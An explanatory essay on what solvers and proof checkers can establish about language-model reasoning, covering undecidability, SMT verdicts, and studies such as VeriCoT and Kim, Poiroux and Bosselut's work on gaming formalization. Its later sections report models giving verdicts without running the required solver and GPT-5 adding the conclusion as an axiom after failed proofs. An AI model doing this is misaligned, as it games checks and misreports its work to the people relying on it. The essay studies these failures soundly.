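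Many everyday arguments still stay within a decidable part of first-order logic. The airline argument mentions only properties of single customers, and there are four kinds of customer, depending on whether they cancelled early and whether they get a refund. Whether the premises and conclusion are true depends only on which kinds occur and which kind $c$ is, so there are 32 cases to check. Both premises are true in four of them, and the conclusion is true in all four, so the argument is valid. This method no longer works if the airline's rules also mention a relation between two people, such as "$x$ booked for $y$", and no algorithm can decide every formula that can be written with such a relation.

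Nonlinear integer arithmetic allows variables to be multiplied together. In 1900 Hilbert posed his tenth problem, which was to find a method for determining whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such method exists, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. They proved that for every semi-decidable set of numbers there is an equation, with one adjustable number $a$, that has a solution exactly when $a$ belongs to the set. If we number all programs, the numbers of the programs that halt form a semi-decidable set. So there is an equation that has a solution for a given $a$ exactly when program number $a$ halts, and a method for determining whether any equation has a solution would solve the halting problem.

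Equations also show why a supplied answer is worth so much. The smallest solution of $x^2 - 61y^2 = 1$ in positive whole numbers is $x = 1{,}766{,}319{,}049$ and $y = 226{,}153{,}980$. Few people would find it by trial and error, but anyone can check it with pencil and paper. (Equations of this particular shape do have a method of solution. The theorem excludes a method that works for all shapes.)

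An equation with no solution has no such easy certificate. We need a proof that every attempt would fail. The Riemann hypothesis is an example because it is equivalent to the claim that a particular polynomial equation has no whole-number solution. Trying numbers could never have confirmed this. The Lean proof confirms it in a finite number of steps.

An SMT solver that receives a nonlinear problem may find an answer, run out of time or return "unknown". A verification system can avoid this by allowing only linear formulas, but then it must omit or distort whatever those formulas can't express. Switching from whole numbers to real numbers can also restore decidability, since an algorithm exists for deciding polynomial statements about the reals. But the switch can change the answer, because $x^2 = 2$ has a real solution and no whole-number one.

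### Bounding the inputs

Another way to make a question decidable is to allow only finitely many inputs. Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, always gives the same output for the same input, and accepts inputs of exactly 1,000 tokens. The number of possible inputs is

$$100{,}000^{1{,}000} = (10^5)^{1{,}000} = 10^{5{,}000}.$$

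The model has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle we can decide whether it ever outputs a given phrase by trying them all. We can check for any other property of its outputs in the same way, provided we have a test that decides whether a given output has that property.

In practice we could test only a tiny fraction of the list. If we had one computer for each of the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe, and each had tested a billion billion inputs a second since the Big Bang, together they would have tested fewer than $10^{116}$ inputs. At a more realistic rate of a million inputs a second, testing every two-token input would take under three hours, and testing every three-token input would take about 32 years.

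A cleverer method might reason about many inputs at once, but it can't be fast in every case. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines the problem of deciding whether a transformer encoder, a network of the general kind behind language models, accepts at least one input. The problem is undecidable for the idealised encoders that theorists usually study. It is decidable when the encoder uses fixed-width numbers, as real computers do, but in some of the settings examined it is NEXPTIME-hard. No algorithm can therefore solve every instance in polynomial time, and unlike many hardness results, this doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP.

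The other drawback is that a guarantee holds only up to the bound. A model that behaves well on every input of 1,000 tokens may misbehave on one of 1,001. Similarly, the equation $x^2 - 61y^2 = 1$ has solutions in positive whole numbers, but a search of all values up to a billion for both $x$ and $y$ would find none.

### Accepting an incomplete checker

Proof assistants and programming languages mostly use a third compromise. The language stays expressive and inputs stay unlimited, and the checker is sound and always halts, but it rejects some correct proofs and programs.

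Lean can check a proof that a function terminates without solving the halting problem. Vergo (2025), in *Can we prove the Lean type checker is undecidable in lean?*, a thread on the Lean users' forum, suggested that Lean has to solve the halting problem because it requires the functions people define to terminate. Mario Carneiro, who wrote lean4lean, replied that Lean's termination check recognises only some of the functions that terminate and rejects the others unless the user supplies a proof. Lean then only has to check that proof, so "no infinite search is required".

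Such a proof usually relies on a whole number that gets smaller at every step and can't go below zero. For example, Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers repeatedly replaces the pair $(a, b)$ with $b$ and the remainder when $a$ is divided by $b$, until the second number is 0. The remainder is always smaller than $b$, so the second number falls each time and the method must stop.

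Carneiro argues that this incompleteness is a deliberate trade-off and has little to do with slow computers. One of his examples is an expression that returns the text "hi" if the Riemann hypothesis is true and the number 1 otherwise. Lean will not accept that this expression always returns text, because it doesn't look for a proof of the hypothesis at that point. A proof would make no difference unless the user supplied it. In exchange, users can predict what Lean will accept and get an answer without waiting for a search.

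A checker can also be incomplete because its developers haven't finished building it. When Sutherland ran an older version of con-leche on the Riemann proof, it gave no verdict because the proof contained a kind of definition it didn't support. A newer version accepted the same proof.

### Predicting termination without proving it

One could try to avoid all these restrictions by asking a language model for the answer without a proof. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, using 2,328 C programs from the 2025 edition of SV-COMP, an international competition for verification software. About 66% of the programs terminate on every input, and the rest run forever on at least one.

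Each model had to classify a program as terminating or non-terminating, or decline to answer. If it chose "non-terminating", it also had to supply a witness, a graph that traces a path into a loop that the program never leaves. The verification tool UAutomizer then checked whether the program could follow that path. Under the competition's scoring, a correct "terminating" earns 2 points and a correct "non-terminating" with a valid witness earns 1, while a wrong "non-terminating" loses 16 points and a wrong "terminating" loses 32.

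OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 were very good at predicting whether programs terminate. Sultan and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's verdicts of one kind that are correct with the share of programs of that kind that it identifies. A score of 1 means both are perfect. GPT-5 scored 0.98 on terminating programs and 0.97 on non-terminating ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98 and 0.96. The older GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, scored 0.73 and 0.49.

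Abstaining when a model's answers conflicted raised its competition score. In a second set-up, Sultan and colleagues took ten answers from a model for each program and recorded the result as "unknown" unless all the definite verdicts agreed. GPT-5's score rose from 3,211 to 3,520 out of 4,079, which would have put it second in the competition, behind the specialised tool PROTON with 3,685. GPT-4o's score rose from −5,145 to 546, mostly because it avoided penalties for wrong answers.

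The witnesses were much worse than the verdicts. UAutomizer accepted a witness for only 41.4% of GPT-5's correct "non-terminating" verdicts and 40.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. By these figures, GPT-5 correctly identified roughly 790 of the 800 non-terminating programs but gave a validated witness for only about 325. None of GPT-5's witnesses failed because of formatting.

These figures probably understate what the models could show. The official competition accepts a witness if any one of several tools validates it, whereas Sultan and colleagues used only UAutomizer. Program length also matters, since GPT-5's rejected witnesses were for programs about twice as long, on average, as those for its accepted witnesses. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced an acceptable witness in 80% of its attempts. This rose to 87% when it only had to state which inputs make the program run forever,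 such as "$x$ is negative and $y$ is positive". Z3 then checked whether this condition was equivalent to one that human annotators had written. Both models are more than a year old, and current ones may do considerably better.

Turing's theorem doesn't rule out these successful predictions, because a program can be right about any finite collection of other programs. But an F1 score of 0.97 only measures a model's performance on this set of programs and doesn't guarantee that its next answer is right. GPT-5 failed on 15% of one group of multi-threaded programs, in which several processes run at once. Someone who receives a verdict without a witness for a new program can't tell whether it is one of the mistakes. With a valid witness, they can find out, usually in under a second, however reliable the model is in general.

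For most programs in the study, though, there was no proof to check, because the models had to justify only "non-terminating" verdicts. A correct "terminating" verdict earned 2 points without a proof, although a wrong one is the more dangerous mistake. A user who insisted on evidence would have had to ask for something like the shrinking number in Euclid's method to support a "terminating" verdict, and would have discarded more than half of GPT-5's correct "non-terminating" verdicts because they lacked a validated witness.

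## What a solver's answer does and does not establish

An SMT solver's answer concerns only the formulas it receives. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks a language model's reasoning step by step, and an example adapted from that paper shows how much the solver's answer leaves out. A child qualifies for a welfare benefit in 2023 if they are under 21 and live with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. The model concludes that Charlie qualifies.

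### Entering the negated conclusion

Let $c$ be Charlie, let $b$ be Bob, and let $\mathrm{age}(x)$ be the age of $x$ in 2023. The argument has four premises:

- Birth year: $\mathrm{birthYear}(c) = 2005$
- Household: $\mathrm{LivesWith}(c,b) \land \mathrm{Parent}(b,c)$
- Benefit rule: $\forall x\,\big((\mathrm{age}(x) < 21 \land \exists y\,(\mathrm{LivesWith}(x,y) \land \mathrm{Parent}(y,x))) \to \mathrm{Qualifies}(x)\big)$
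- Age rule: $\forall x\,\big(\mathrm{age}(x) \le 2023 - \mathrm{birthYear}(x)\big)$

Here $\forall x$ means "for every $x$", $\exists y$ means "there is a $y$ such that", and $\land$ means "and". The age rule is not in the original text. It uses "at most" instead of "equals" because people are a year younger until their birthday.

The solver receives the four premises and the negated conclusion, $\neg\mathrm{Qualifies}(c)$. Charlie is at most 18 by the age rule, so he is under 21. He lives with Bob, his parent. The benefit rule then implies that he qualifies, which contradicts the negated conclusion. No situation makes all five formulas true, so the solver returns "unsat" and the argument is valid.

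What "sat" and "unsat" imply about a claim depends on whether the user entered the claim or its negation, and language models sometimes enter the wrong one. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025) shows four programs that a model wrote for a question comparing how many people are related to Genghis Khan and to Julius Caesar. In all four, the model enters "more for Genghis Khan" as a premise and then has the solver check whether the formulas can be true together. They can, but this shows only that the claim is compatible with the other premises. The model apparently made up some of the numbers in those premises, since one program has at least a million for Genghis Khan and at most 500,000 for Caesar, while another has 16 and 1.

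### Changing the benefits argument

If we leave out the age rule, the solver returns "sat". Its counterexample might have Charlie born in 2005 and 40 years old in 2023. The solver treats $\mathrm{birthYear}$ and $\mathrm{age}$ as unrelated labels unless a premise connects them. Human readers supply the connection without noticing, so arguments in ordinary language rarely state it.

Suppose the age rule is back in place, but Charlie was really born in 1999 and someone typed 2005 by mistake. The solver receives the same formulas as in the original argument, so it returns "unsat" again. The argument is still valid, but it isn't sound. Charlie turned 24 in 2023 and was too old to qualify under this rule.

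Translating "and" as "or" may or may not change the verdict, depending on where the mistake is. If it is in the benefit rule, anyone who is under 21 *or* lives with a parent qualifies. The solver still returns "unsat" for Charlie, who does qualify, so checking his case would not reveal the mistake. But a 50-year-old who lives with her mother would now qualify. If the mistake is in the household premise, so that Charlie lives with Bob *or* Bob is his parent, the solver returns "sat" because there is a counterexample in which Bob is only Charlie's flatmate.

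Finally, an income test could require the parent to also earn less than 600 dollars a week. Bob works at most 30 hours a week for at most 19 dollars an hour, so he earns at most 570 dollars and Charlie still qualifies. But Bob's pay is the product of two unknown numbers, which makes the arithmetic nonlinear, so Z3 may fail to solve the problem. Z3 can solve many nonlinear problems, according to *Arithmetic*, another page of Microsoft's Z3 guide, and it would probably solve one this simple.

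An "unknown" or a timeout does not establish whether the formulas can be satisfied. A solver asked for three integers whose cubes add up to 42 would very likely time out, yet Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found such integers in 2019, each 17 digits long. A solver may still print values after "unknown", but they need not be a counterexample. *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026), which specifies the input language that most solvers share, requires the values to satisfy the formulas only if the answer was "sat".

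### Contradictory premises

Suppose Charlie's file contains two forms, one giving his birth year as 2005 and the other as 2006, and both go in as premises. Either year alone would qualify him. With both, the solver returns "unsat" for "Charlie qualifies", but also for "Charlie does not qualify" and "Bob is 400 years old". This is vacuous validity, as with the airline's contradictory refund rules.

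We can also derive the absurd conclusion line by line:

1. Charlie was born in 2005. (premise)
2. Charlie was not born in 2005. (from the premise that he was born in 2006)
3. Charlie was born in 2005 or Bob is 400 years old. (from line 1, because an "or" statement is true if either part is)
4. Bob is 400 years old. (from lines 2 and 3, because line 2 rules out the first part)

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), William of Soissons discovered this argument in the twelfth century, though it is now named after the philosopher C. I. Lewis. Paraconsistent logics block the derivation, for example by rejecting the step to line 4. One practical reason to use them is that a large database may contain undetected contradictions, which would otherwise produce spurious answers. Standard SMT solvers use classical logic, which allows every step of the argument.

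Rules that a human reader would reconcile can easily contradict each other when translated into logic. Suppose a later paragraph of the benefit rules excludes anyone with a full-time job, and Charlie has one. A person would read the exclusion as an exception. If the translator enters it as a separate premise, it implies that Charlie doesn't qualify, while the benefit rule still implies that he does. In classical logic, adding a premise never cancels a conclusion that already followed, so the translator has to write the exception into the benefit rule.

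A consistent set of rules can also contradict the facts of a particular case. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) used a language model to translate 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into one set of formulas, which Z3 found to be consistent. One requirement concerns venous pressure falling below its lower limit. Another requires the pressure to stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. The translation turns "must stay above" into "is above", so the pressure is never too low in any situation that satisfies the formulas. If someone asked what the machine must do when the pressure is too low, that fact would contradict the rules, and the solver would accept any answer because anything follows from a contradiction.

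### What "unsat" leaves open

If the solver has no relevant bug, "unsat" for the premises and the negated conclusion establishes that this formula follows from these formulas. That is a strong result, because it covers every situation the formulas allow and doesn't depend on trusting the model that wrote the argument. Some solvers can also print a proof for another program to check. One of them is cvc5, as its tutorial page *SMT Solver Outputs* explains. But the verdict leaves several questions open:

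- Are the premises true? The solver returned the same answer whether Charlie was born in 2005 or 1999.
- Is the translation faithful? A translator can even repair a mistake that the check should have caught. In one test in *FaithformBench* (2026), researchers altered a step in a word problem to read $2 \times 54 = 118$. A model from the company StepFun translated it into a Lean theorem with the correct product, 108, so the proof went through.
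- Does the conclusion answer the question? Someone who asks in 2026 whether Charlie qualifies learns nothing from a proof about 2023, since he turns 21 in 2026. In another *FaithformBench* test, GPT-5.2 replaced a step with the theorem $12 = 12$, which is true and useless.
- Did the model reach its answer this way? It may have guessed that Charlie qualifies and written the argument afterwards. The formulas would be the same, and so would the verdict. A valid argument about Charlie is therefore weak evidence about how the model will handle the next applicant.

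### Why "not valid" does not mean "false"

When a solver returns "sat" for the premises and the negated conclusion, the premises don't force the conclusion to be true, but they don't necessarily rule it out either. For example, without the age rule in the premises, the solver rejected the conclusion that Charlie qualifies, even though he did qualify.

To find out whether the premises rule a claim out, the user has to enter the premises with the claim itself, as well as with its negation. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) uses this pair of queries. There are four possible combinations of "sat" and "unsat":

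| Premises and claim | Premises and negated claim | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| sat | unsat | The claim follows | "Charlie qualifies", from all four premises |
| unsat | sat | The negation follows | "Charlie is 25", from all four premises |
| sat | sat | Neither follows | "Charlie qualifies", without the age rule |
| unsat | unsat | The premises contradict one another | Any claim, once the file has two birth years |

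Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the same distinctions in *Sequent-Prover* and assign no status to a claim if the solver returns "unknown", times out or rejects the formulas as malformed.

If we enter Charlie's true birth year, 1999, neither "Charlie qualifies" nor its negation follows. The age rule now implies only that he is at most 24, so he could still be under 21. We can fix this by adding that nobody is more than one year younger than the difference between the years, which makes Charlie 23 or 24. This still doesn't imply that he fails to qualify, because the benefit rule only gives sufficient conditions for qualifying, and some other rule might cover him. To derive that he fails to qualify, we must also change the benefit rule's "if" to "if and only if". The people who wrote the rule may well have meant that, but the solver can't determine whether they did.

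An unsupported claim is easy to confuse with a contradicted one. Feng, Weir and colleagues write that their system would report "Charlie is at most 15" as inconsistent with the age rule. But that rule implies only that Charlie is at most 18, which would also be true if Charlie were 15. The claim doesn't follow from their premises, but nothing in them contradicts it.

The confusion can also cost someone money. *ATA* (2025) describes a system for insurance claims that treats a claim as not covered if the solver finds a counterexample. This policy may be reasonable if claimants have to prove their case and the formulas contain every relevant fact and rule. Otherwise, a claim can be refused because the translator left something out. Under the same policy, Charlie would lose his benefit because the formulas didn't include how ages relate to birth years.

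### Cheap extra checks

Once someone has translated the argument, further queries take little work. Microsoft's *Basic Commands* describes Z3's "push" and "pop" commands, which let the user enter the premises once, then add a formula, run a check, and remove the formula.

The most useful extra query is to check the premises alone, including the facts of the case. "Unsat" means that the premises contradict each other, so any positive verdict is vacuous. "Sat" rules this out, and the values the solver prints are worth reading because they can show what the premises leave out. For example, the four premises allow Charlie to be minus 40 years old and Bob to be his own parent, though neither affects this argument. Premises can be consistent and still false, so the wrong birth year would pass this check.

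Proof assistants allow a similar check. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a tool that replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one and tests whether the proof still works. If it does, the hypotheses probably contradict one another. The developers added this tool after finding contradictory hypotheses in a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, functions used in optics. The theorem had passed an earlier check for faithfulness, which translated it back into ordinary language.

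A conclusion can be trivially true even when the premises are consistent. "If Charlie is 25, he gets double" follows from the four premises because they rule out his being 25. To catch this, the user checks whether the "if" part can be true given the premises. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) traces the first formal definition of this problem to Beatty and Bryant in 1994. Commercial model checkers, which verify hardware and software designs, now routinely check for it, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026).

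After "unsat", the solver can also report which formulas it used by returning an unsat core, a subset of the formulas that is already unsatisfiable. In the original benefits argument, the core consists of all four premises and the negated conclusion. If we add the premise that Bob is left-handed, the solver can leave it out of the core, and a reader who wants to know whether Charlie qualifies needn't check it. Barrett and colleagues don't require the core to be as small as possible. The core also includes only formulas that the user has labelled, so an unlabelled premise may be essential and still not appear.

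If every formula has a label and the core doesn't contain the negated conclusion, the premises contradict one another. But contradictory premises can also produce a core that does contain it. With both birth years in the file, the solver could return the two birth-year premises, which would expose the contradiction. It could also return the 2005 premise with the household premise, the two rules and the negated conclusion, which looks like the core of a good argument. The premises therefore still need to be checked for consistency without the negated conclusion.

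None of these checks tests the translation against the original text. But a solver can compare two translations by searching for a situation that one allows and the other rules out. For the "and" and "or" versions of the benefit rule, it could find a 50-year-old who lives with a parent and doesn't qualify. Anyone who knows the rule can then see which version is wrong.

Hall and Eiers used such comparisons to look for ambiguity. They had a model translate each of 64 dialysis requirements five times, and 12 of them produced translations that weren't equivalent. In their illustration, the translations of a temperature range from 33°C to 40°C differ on whether the endpoints are allowed. After the model reworded the 12 requirements, its translations of each one were equivalent. This shows that the model interprets the new wording consistently, but its interpretation may still not be what the requirement's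 writers meant, so the system gives the final wording to a person to review.

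## Experiments in which solvers check model reasoning

In 2023 several research groups began using language models to translate problems into formulas and solvers to find the answers. SatLM (by Ye and colleagues), LINC and Logic-LM all worked in roughly this way. Early results were mixed. *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (Raza and Milic-Frayling, 2025) compares Logic-LM with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step before it answers. With GPT-4, Logic-LM correctly answered 43.0% of a set of law-school entrance questions, against 35.1% for chain of thought. On PrOntoQA, a set of artificial deductions about fictional characters, Logic-LM scored 83.2% and chain of thought 98.8%.

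### Translating the whole question

*Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* makes the same kind of comparison for five models from around the start of 2025. Each model answered questions in ordinary text and also translated them into formulas for Z3 to solve. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first in text and then with Z3.

| Model | StrategyQA | PrOntoQA | ProofWriter | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
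| o3-mini | 78.3 → 79.8 | 100 → 99.8 | 88.9 → 94.2 | 94.5 → 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 82.9 → 67.2 | 100 → 45.0 | 80.6 → 58.0 | 93.3 → 59.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 85.8 → 77.6 | 99.4 → 74.4 | 94.2 → 49.4 | 92.5 → 52.0 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 71.9 → 53.6 | 98.2 → 90.0 | 49.0 → 66.6 | 90.1 → 56.3 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 Lite | 67.6 → 45.0 | 99.8 → 99.8 | 40.6 → 75.4 | 90.2 → 73.2 |

StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that need general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. In the other three datasets, the task is to determine what follows from given premises. ProofWriter and PrOntoQA use short, regular sentences generated by a program, while FOLIO uses more natural sentences written by people.

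Translation helped in 4 of the 20 cases, made no difference in one and hurt in the other 15. It helped on ProofWriter, mainly for models that reasoned badly in text, though DeepSeek R1 did far worse there with the solver than without it. The paper's abstract describes the results as a gain on logical tasks and a loss on factual ones, but the 44.5-point loss it cites is o3-mini's on FOLIO, a logic dataset, and DeepSeek-v3 lost even more on PrOntoQA, another logic dataset.

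Because translation fails so often, it would be useful to know which translations are likely to be wrong. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* tests whether a model's translations are less reliable when they vary more between attempts. For o3-mini on ProofWriter, one measure of this variation rated a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 93% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. However, the test used only 100 questions and o3-mini makes few mistakes on this dataset, so the figure is based on very few errors. For Gemini Flash 2.0 Lite, the same measure reached only 54% on the same dataset.

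*A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-5, on three kinds of scheduling task and a logic puzzle. The models either solved the problems directly or wrote programs to solve them, using Z3 or a search written in ordinary Python. Solving directly worked better in 15 or 16 of the 24 pairings of model and dataset (the paper gives both figures). Scheduling should suit a solver better, because the number of possible schedules grows very quickly while the list of conditions stays short. But the programs also did poorly on problems with more conditions. In 10 of 12 cases, the models solved less than half as many problems in the most constrained fifth as in the least constrained fifth.

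Most of the faulty programs that Amonkar and colleagues examined by hand contained a wrong condition, such as 9:16 where the text had 9:18. Z3 can't detect such an error because it works only from the conditions it is given. The models could usually repair a program that crashed or found no schedule, but they received no error message when a program found a schedule that broke the real conditions.

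Testing a translation on examples can catch some of these mistakes. In Raza and Milic-Frayling's system, the model makes up one case that a rule allows and one that it forbids, and Z3 checks whether the formula allows the first and forbids the second. One law-school question includes the rule that Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. The rule forbids a case in which both repair televisions. If the model mistranslates the rule as "there is some type of machine that they don't both repair", the formula allows this case, and the check reveals the error.

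On the law-school questions, 21.7% of answers passed all these tests. Of those, 94.0% matched the dataset's answers, and 100% did once Raza and Milic-Frayling had corrected errors in the dataset. Because only about 50 answers passed, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. The user also has to check the other 78% of answers some other way.

### Checking a written argument step by step

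VeriCoT, the system of Feng and colleagues from which the example of Charlie's benefits comes, leaves the reasoning to the model and uses the solver to check it. The model first writes an argument in ordinary language. The system then takes each step in turn:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula. If several attempts fail, the system marks the step as untranslatable.
2. Z3 tests whether the formula contradicts the statements accepted so far.
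3. If it doesn't, Z3 tests whether the formula follows from them.
4. If it doesn't follow, the model looks for extra premises in the question, in the source documents or in common sense. The system discards any that contradict what it has already accepted. If the step still doesn't follow, the system marks it as ungrounded.
5. As an option, another call to a language model judges whether each extra premise really is in the source or is acceptable as common sense.

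The argument passes if every step follows. Feng and colleagues ran the system with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ProofWriter, on biomedical questions from BioASQ, and on the tax-law questions in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. The table shows their results as percentages, and the column on failing arguments is calculated from their other figures.

| Dataset | Arguments that pass | Correct answers, passing arguments | Correct answers, failing arguments | Correct answers overall |
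|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2 | 94.1 | 61 | 75.8 |
| BioASQ | 25.3 | 84.3 | 80 | 81.4 |
| LegalBench (tax law) | 15.2 | 87.0 | 79 | 80.0 |

Feng and colleagues call a pass a strong predictor of a correct answer, which is true on ProofWriter but not on BioASQ, where an answer whose argument passes is only about four percentage points more likely to be right than one whose argument fails. In tax law the difference is about eight points, but a fail is still weak evidence of a mistake, because 79% of the answers with failing arguments were correct.

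Most passes depend on premises that the system adds. When Feng and colleagues switched off the search for premises, the pass rate fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% in tax law. Ordinary arguments leave many premises unstated, so a checker that does not add them rejects nearly everything.

Filling the gaps is risky because the model searches for any premise that would make the step follow. For the first step of the argument about Charlie, which gives his birth year and household, the premise it found was identical to the step itself. Z3 therefore confirmed only that the statement follows from itself, and whether the step was correct depended on whether the model had read the file correctly. Feng and colleagues note that the system could list "the sky is purple" as a necessary premise, which is why they added the judge. In tax law, the judge, which is another language model,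 accepted 93.5% of the premises that came from the sources and 83.9% of those that came from common sense.

The system can also send its objections back to the model and prompt it for a better argument. This raised the pass rate from 45.2% to 60.1% on ProofWriter and from 15.2% to 25.2% in tax law. Accuracy changed little, going from 75.8% to 74.1% on ProofWriter and from 80.0% to 81.4% in tax law. Training a smaller model to prefer passing arguments raised its pass rate by about four points and changed its accuracy by less than one. A higher pass rate therefore doesn't mean that the model has become more accurate, though it may still be worthwhile for someone who wants an argument that a person can inspect.

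In *FoVer*, Pei, Du and Jin (2025) also let a model add common knowledge before Z3 checks an argument. They tested this on REVEAL, a set of arguments by language models that people have labelled as logically correct or incorrect. On the questions about concrete facts, GPT-4o agreed with the human labels 55.0% of the time when it judged the arguments directly and 74.2% of the time with Z3. On arguments from StrategyQA, whose wording is vaguer, agreement was 79.2% when GPT-4o judged directly and 59.2% with Z3.

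Adding common knowledge as premises improved these results except on ProofWriter, where it made them worse. ProofWriter's made-up rules often contradict the real world, so the added premises conflicted with the given ones, which makes FoVer stop with an error. Undecidability hardly mattered by comparison. In about 1% of cases, Z3 timed out before determining whether the formulas were satisfiable.

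### Contracts and unstated assumptions

How much a checker may add is a practical question in law. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues studied it in *Know Your Limits* (2026) using ContractNLI, a public dataset based on 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each item pairs a contract passage with a claim about the contract. The claim may follow from the passage, contradict it, or do neither, and is then labelled "neutral".

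The original labels record how a reader would interpret the contract. Wang and colleagues relabelled several hundred items by strict logic. In one item, the passage allows the recipient to use confidential information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed, and the claim is that the recipient may not use it for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. Many people would accept the claim, but it follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, so the strict label is "neutral".

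The new standard changed 109 labels, which is either 22% or 27% of the items, since the paper gives the total as 500 in one place and 400 in another. Of the changed labels, 89 became "neutral". Even under strict logic, two annotators agreed on only 81.0% of items. They mostly disagreed over whether a claim followed or was neutral, and a logician decided those cases and the other disagreements.

Wang and colleagues then added variants to bring the total to 610 items and compared three ways of labelling them. In the first, a model read the text and answered directly. In the second, it translated the text into formulas and worked out the answer from them itself. In the third, Z3 computed the answer from the model's formulas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 63.1%, 83.0% and 74.5% respectively. The other four models did worst with Z3, scoring between 42.1% and 60.3%, compared with 55.9% to 68.4% when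 they answered directly from the text. Labelling every item "neutral" would have scored 48%.

Models that answered directly from the text and the Z3 solver tended to err in opposite directions. The models often found that a claim followed when the strict label was "neutral", because they supplied a missing assumption without mentioning it. Z3 more often returned "neutral" for a claim that does follow, because the translation had left out an assumption that readers take for granted. Wang and colleagues had told the models to write such assumptions as explicit formulas, but the models also invented some, such as duties that continue after the contract ends.

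The study reports 74.5% accuracy for Claude with Z3, which implies an error rate of 25.5%, but its breakdown of those errors by type adds up to only 12%. If the breakdown is right, Claude was more accurate with Z3 than without it, and the study's general finding that models score higher without the solver would not hold for Claude, its best model.

Most worryingly, when the models worked from the formulas, they often answered without running the solver, despite instructions to run it. Wang and colleagues call it "scope laundering" when a model reports that a claim follows from the passage or contradicts it, but Z3 returns "neutral" on the same formulas. The rate ranged from 15.3% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Excluding code that didn't work lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6%. A reader who sees formulas followed by a verdict would assume that the verdict came from the solver.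 A simple remedy is for the system to run the solver itself and take the verdict from the solver's output instead of the model's account.

### Whether models bend the translation

A model that controls the translation could also get a proof accepted by changing what it has to prove. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) looked for this in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, using Lean instead of a solver. They took 203 problems from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, a set of multi-step reasoning problems. Each model had to write the premises as axioms, state the conclusion as a theorem and prove either the theorem or its negation. If it could do neither, it could answer "uncertain".

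The researchers count a mistranslation as gaming if it lets a proof go through that a faithful translation would have blocked, whatever the model intended. To provoke gaming, they told the models in some runs which answer to prove. In others, they also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough and removed the example that showed how to admit failure.

When Kim and colleagues asked for a proof of the wrong answer, the models mostly reported that they couldn't find one. When the models chose their own answer, they were right in 94% to 98% of the cases where they answered true or false. A language model judged 124 wrong answers with accepted proofs and found an unfaithful translation in 29 of them. Asking for a proof of the wrong answer raised the share of unfaithful translations among these wrong answers from 16.0% to 34.7%.

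For the other 95 wrong answers, Lean accepted the proof and the judge found the translation faithful. If the translation were faithful, the conclusion would follow from the premises and the answer would be right, so either the judge missed a mistranslation or the problem itself is flawed. Kim and colleagues found cases of both. The judge overlooked a translation that turned designs *by* Max into designs that Max *adores*, and seven of the FOLIO problems have contradictory premises, from which any conclusion follows. In one of them, everyone with a student job needs to earn money, Hannah has a student job, and if Hannah needs to earn money then she doesn't need to.

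Results changed when Kim and colleagues split the work into two stages. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, then was told in a separate request to prove the theorem without changing either. Despite this instruction, GPT-5 added an axiom in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that the judge classified, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. This tended to happen after earlier proof attempts had failed. DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once, but it sometimes avoided the same difficulty by mistranslating a premise in the first stage.

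A FOLIO problem about the Olympics shows both behaviors. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games. A proof needs a rule that whoever won the most medals in the host city won the most medals at the games. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, failed to find a proof and added the conclusion as an axiom, but then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the games instead of the city, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its written reasoning included a remark that this reading would make the theorem trivial.

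GPT-5 changed the axioms during the proof, which a program can detect by comparing the axioms before and after. That comparison can't detect what DeepSeek-R1 did, because the axioms never change, and the judge missed it too. Separating translation from proof is therefore useful mainly because it leaves a record of tampering. The separation also reduced accuracy, from 85.3% to 69.9% for GPT-5 on FOLIO.

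Kim and colleagues classify 17 of GPT-5's extra axioms as world knowledge, meaning common-sense facts that the problem doesn't state, and count them as errors. VeriCoT and FoVer add such facts on purpose. Both policies are defensible, because adding even a true fact is a mistake when the goal is to check what follows from the stated premises alone, but leaving out an obvious one can be a mistake when the goal is to check whether the conclusion is true. An "unfaithful translation" in one experiment may be a success in another, so we can't compare error rates between studies without knowing which goal each study had.

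### Valid arguments and the model's own reasoning

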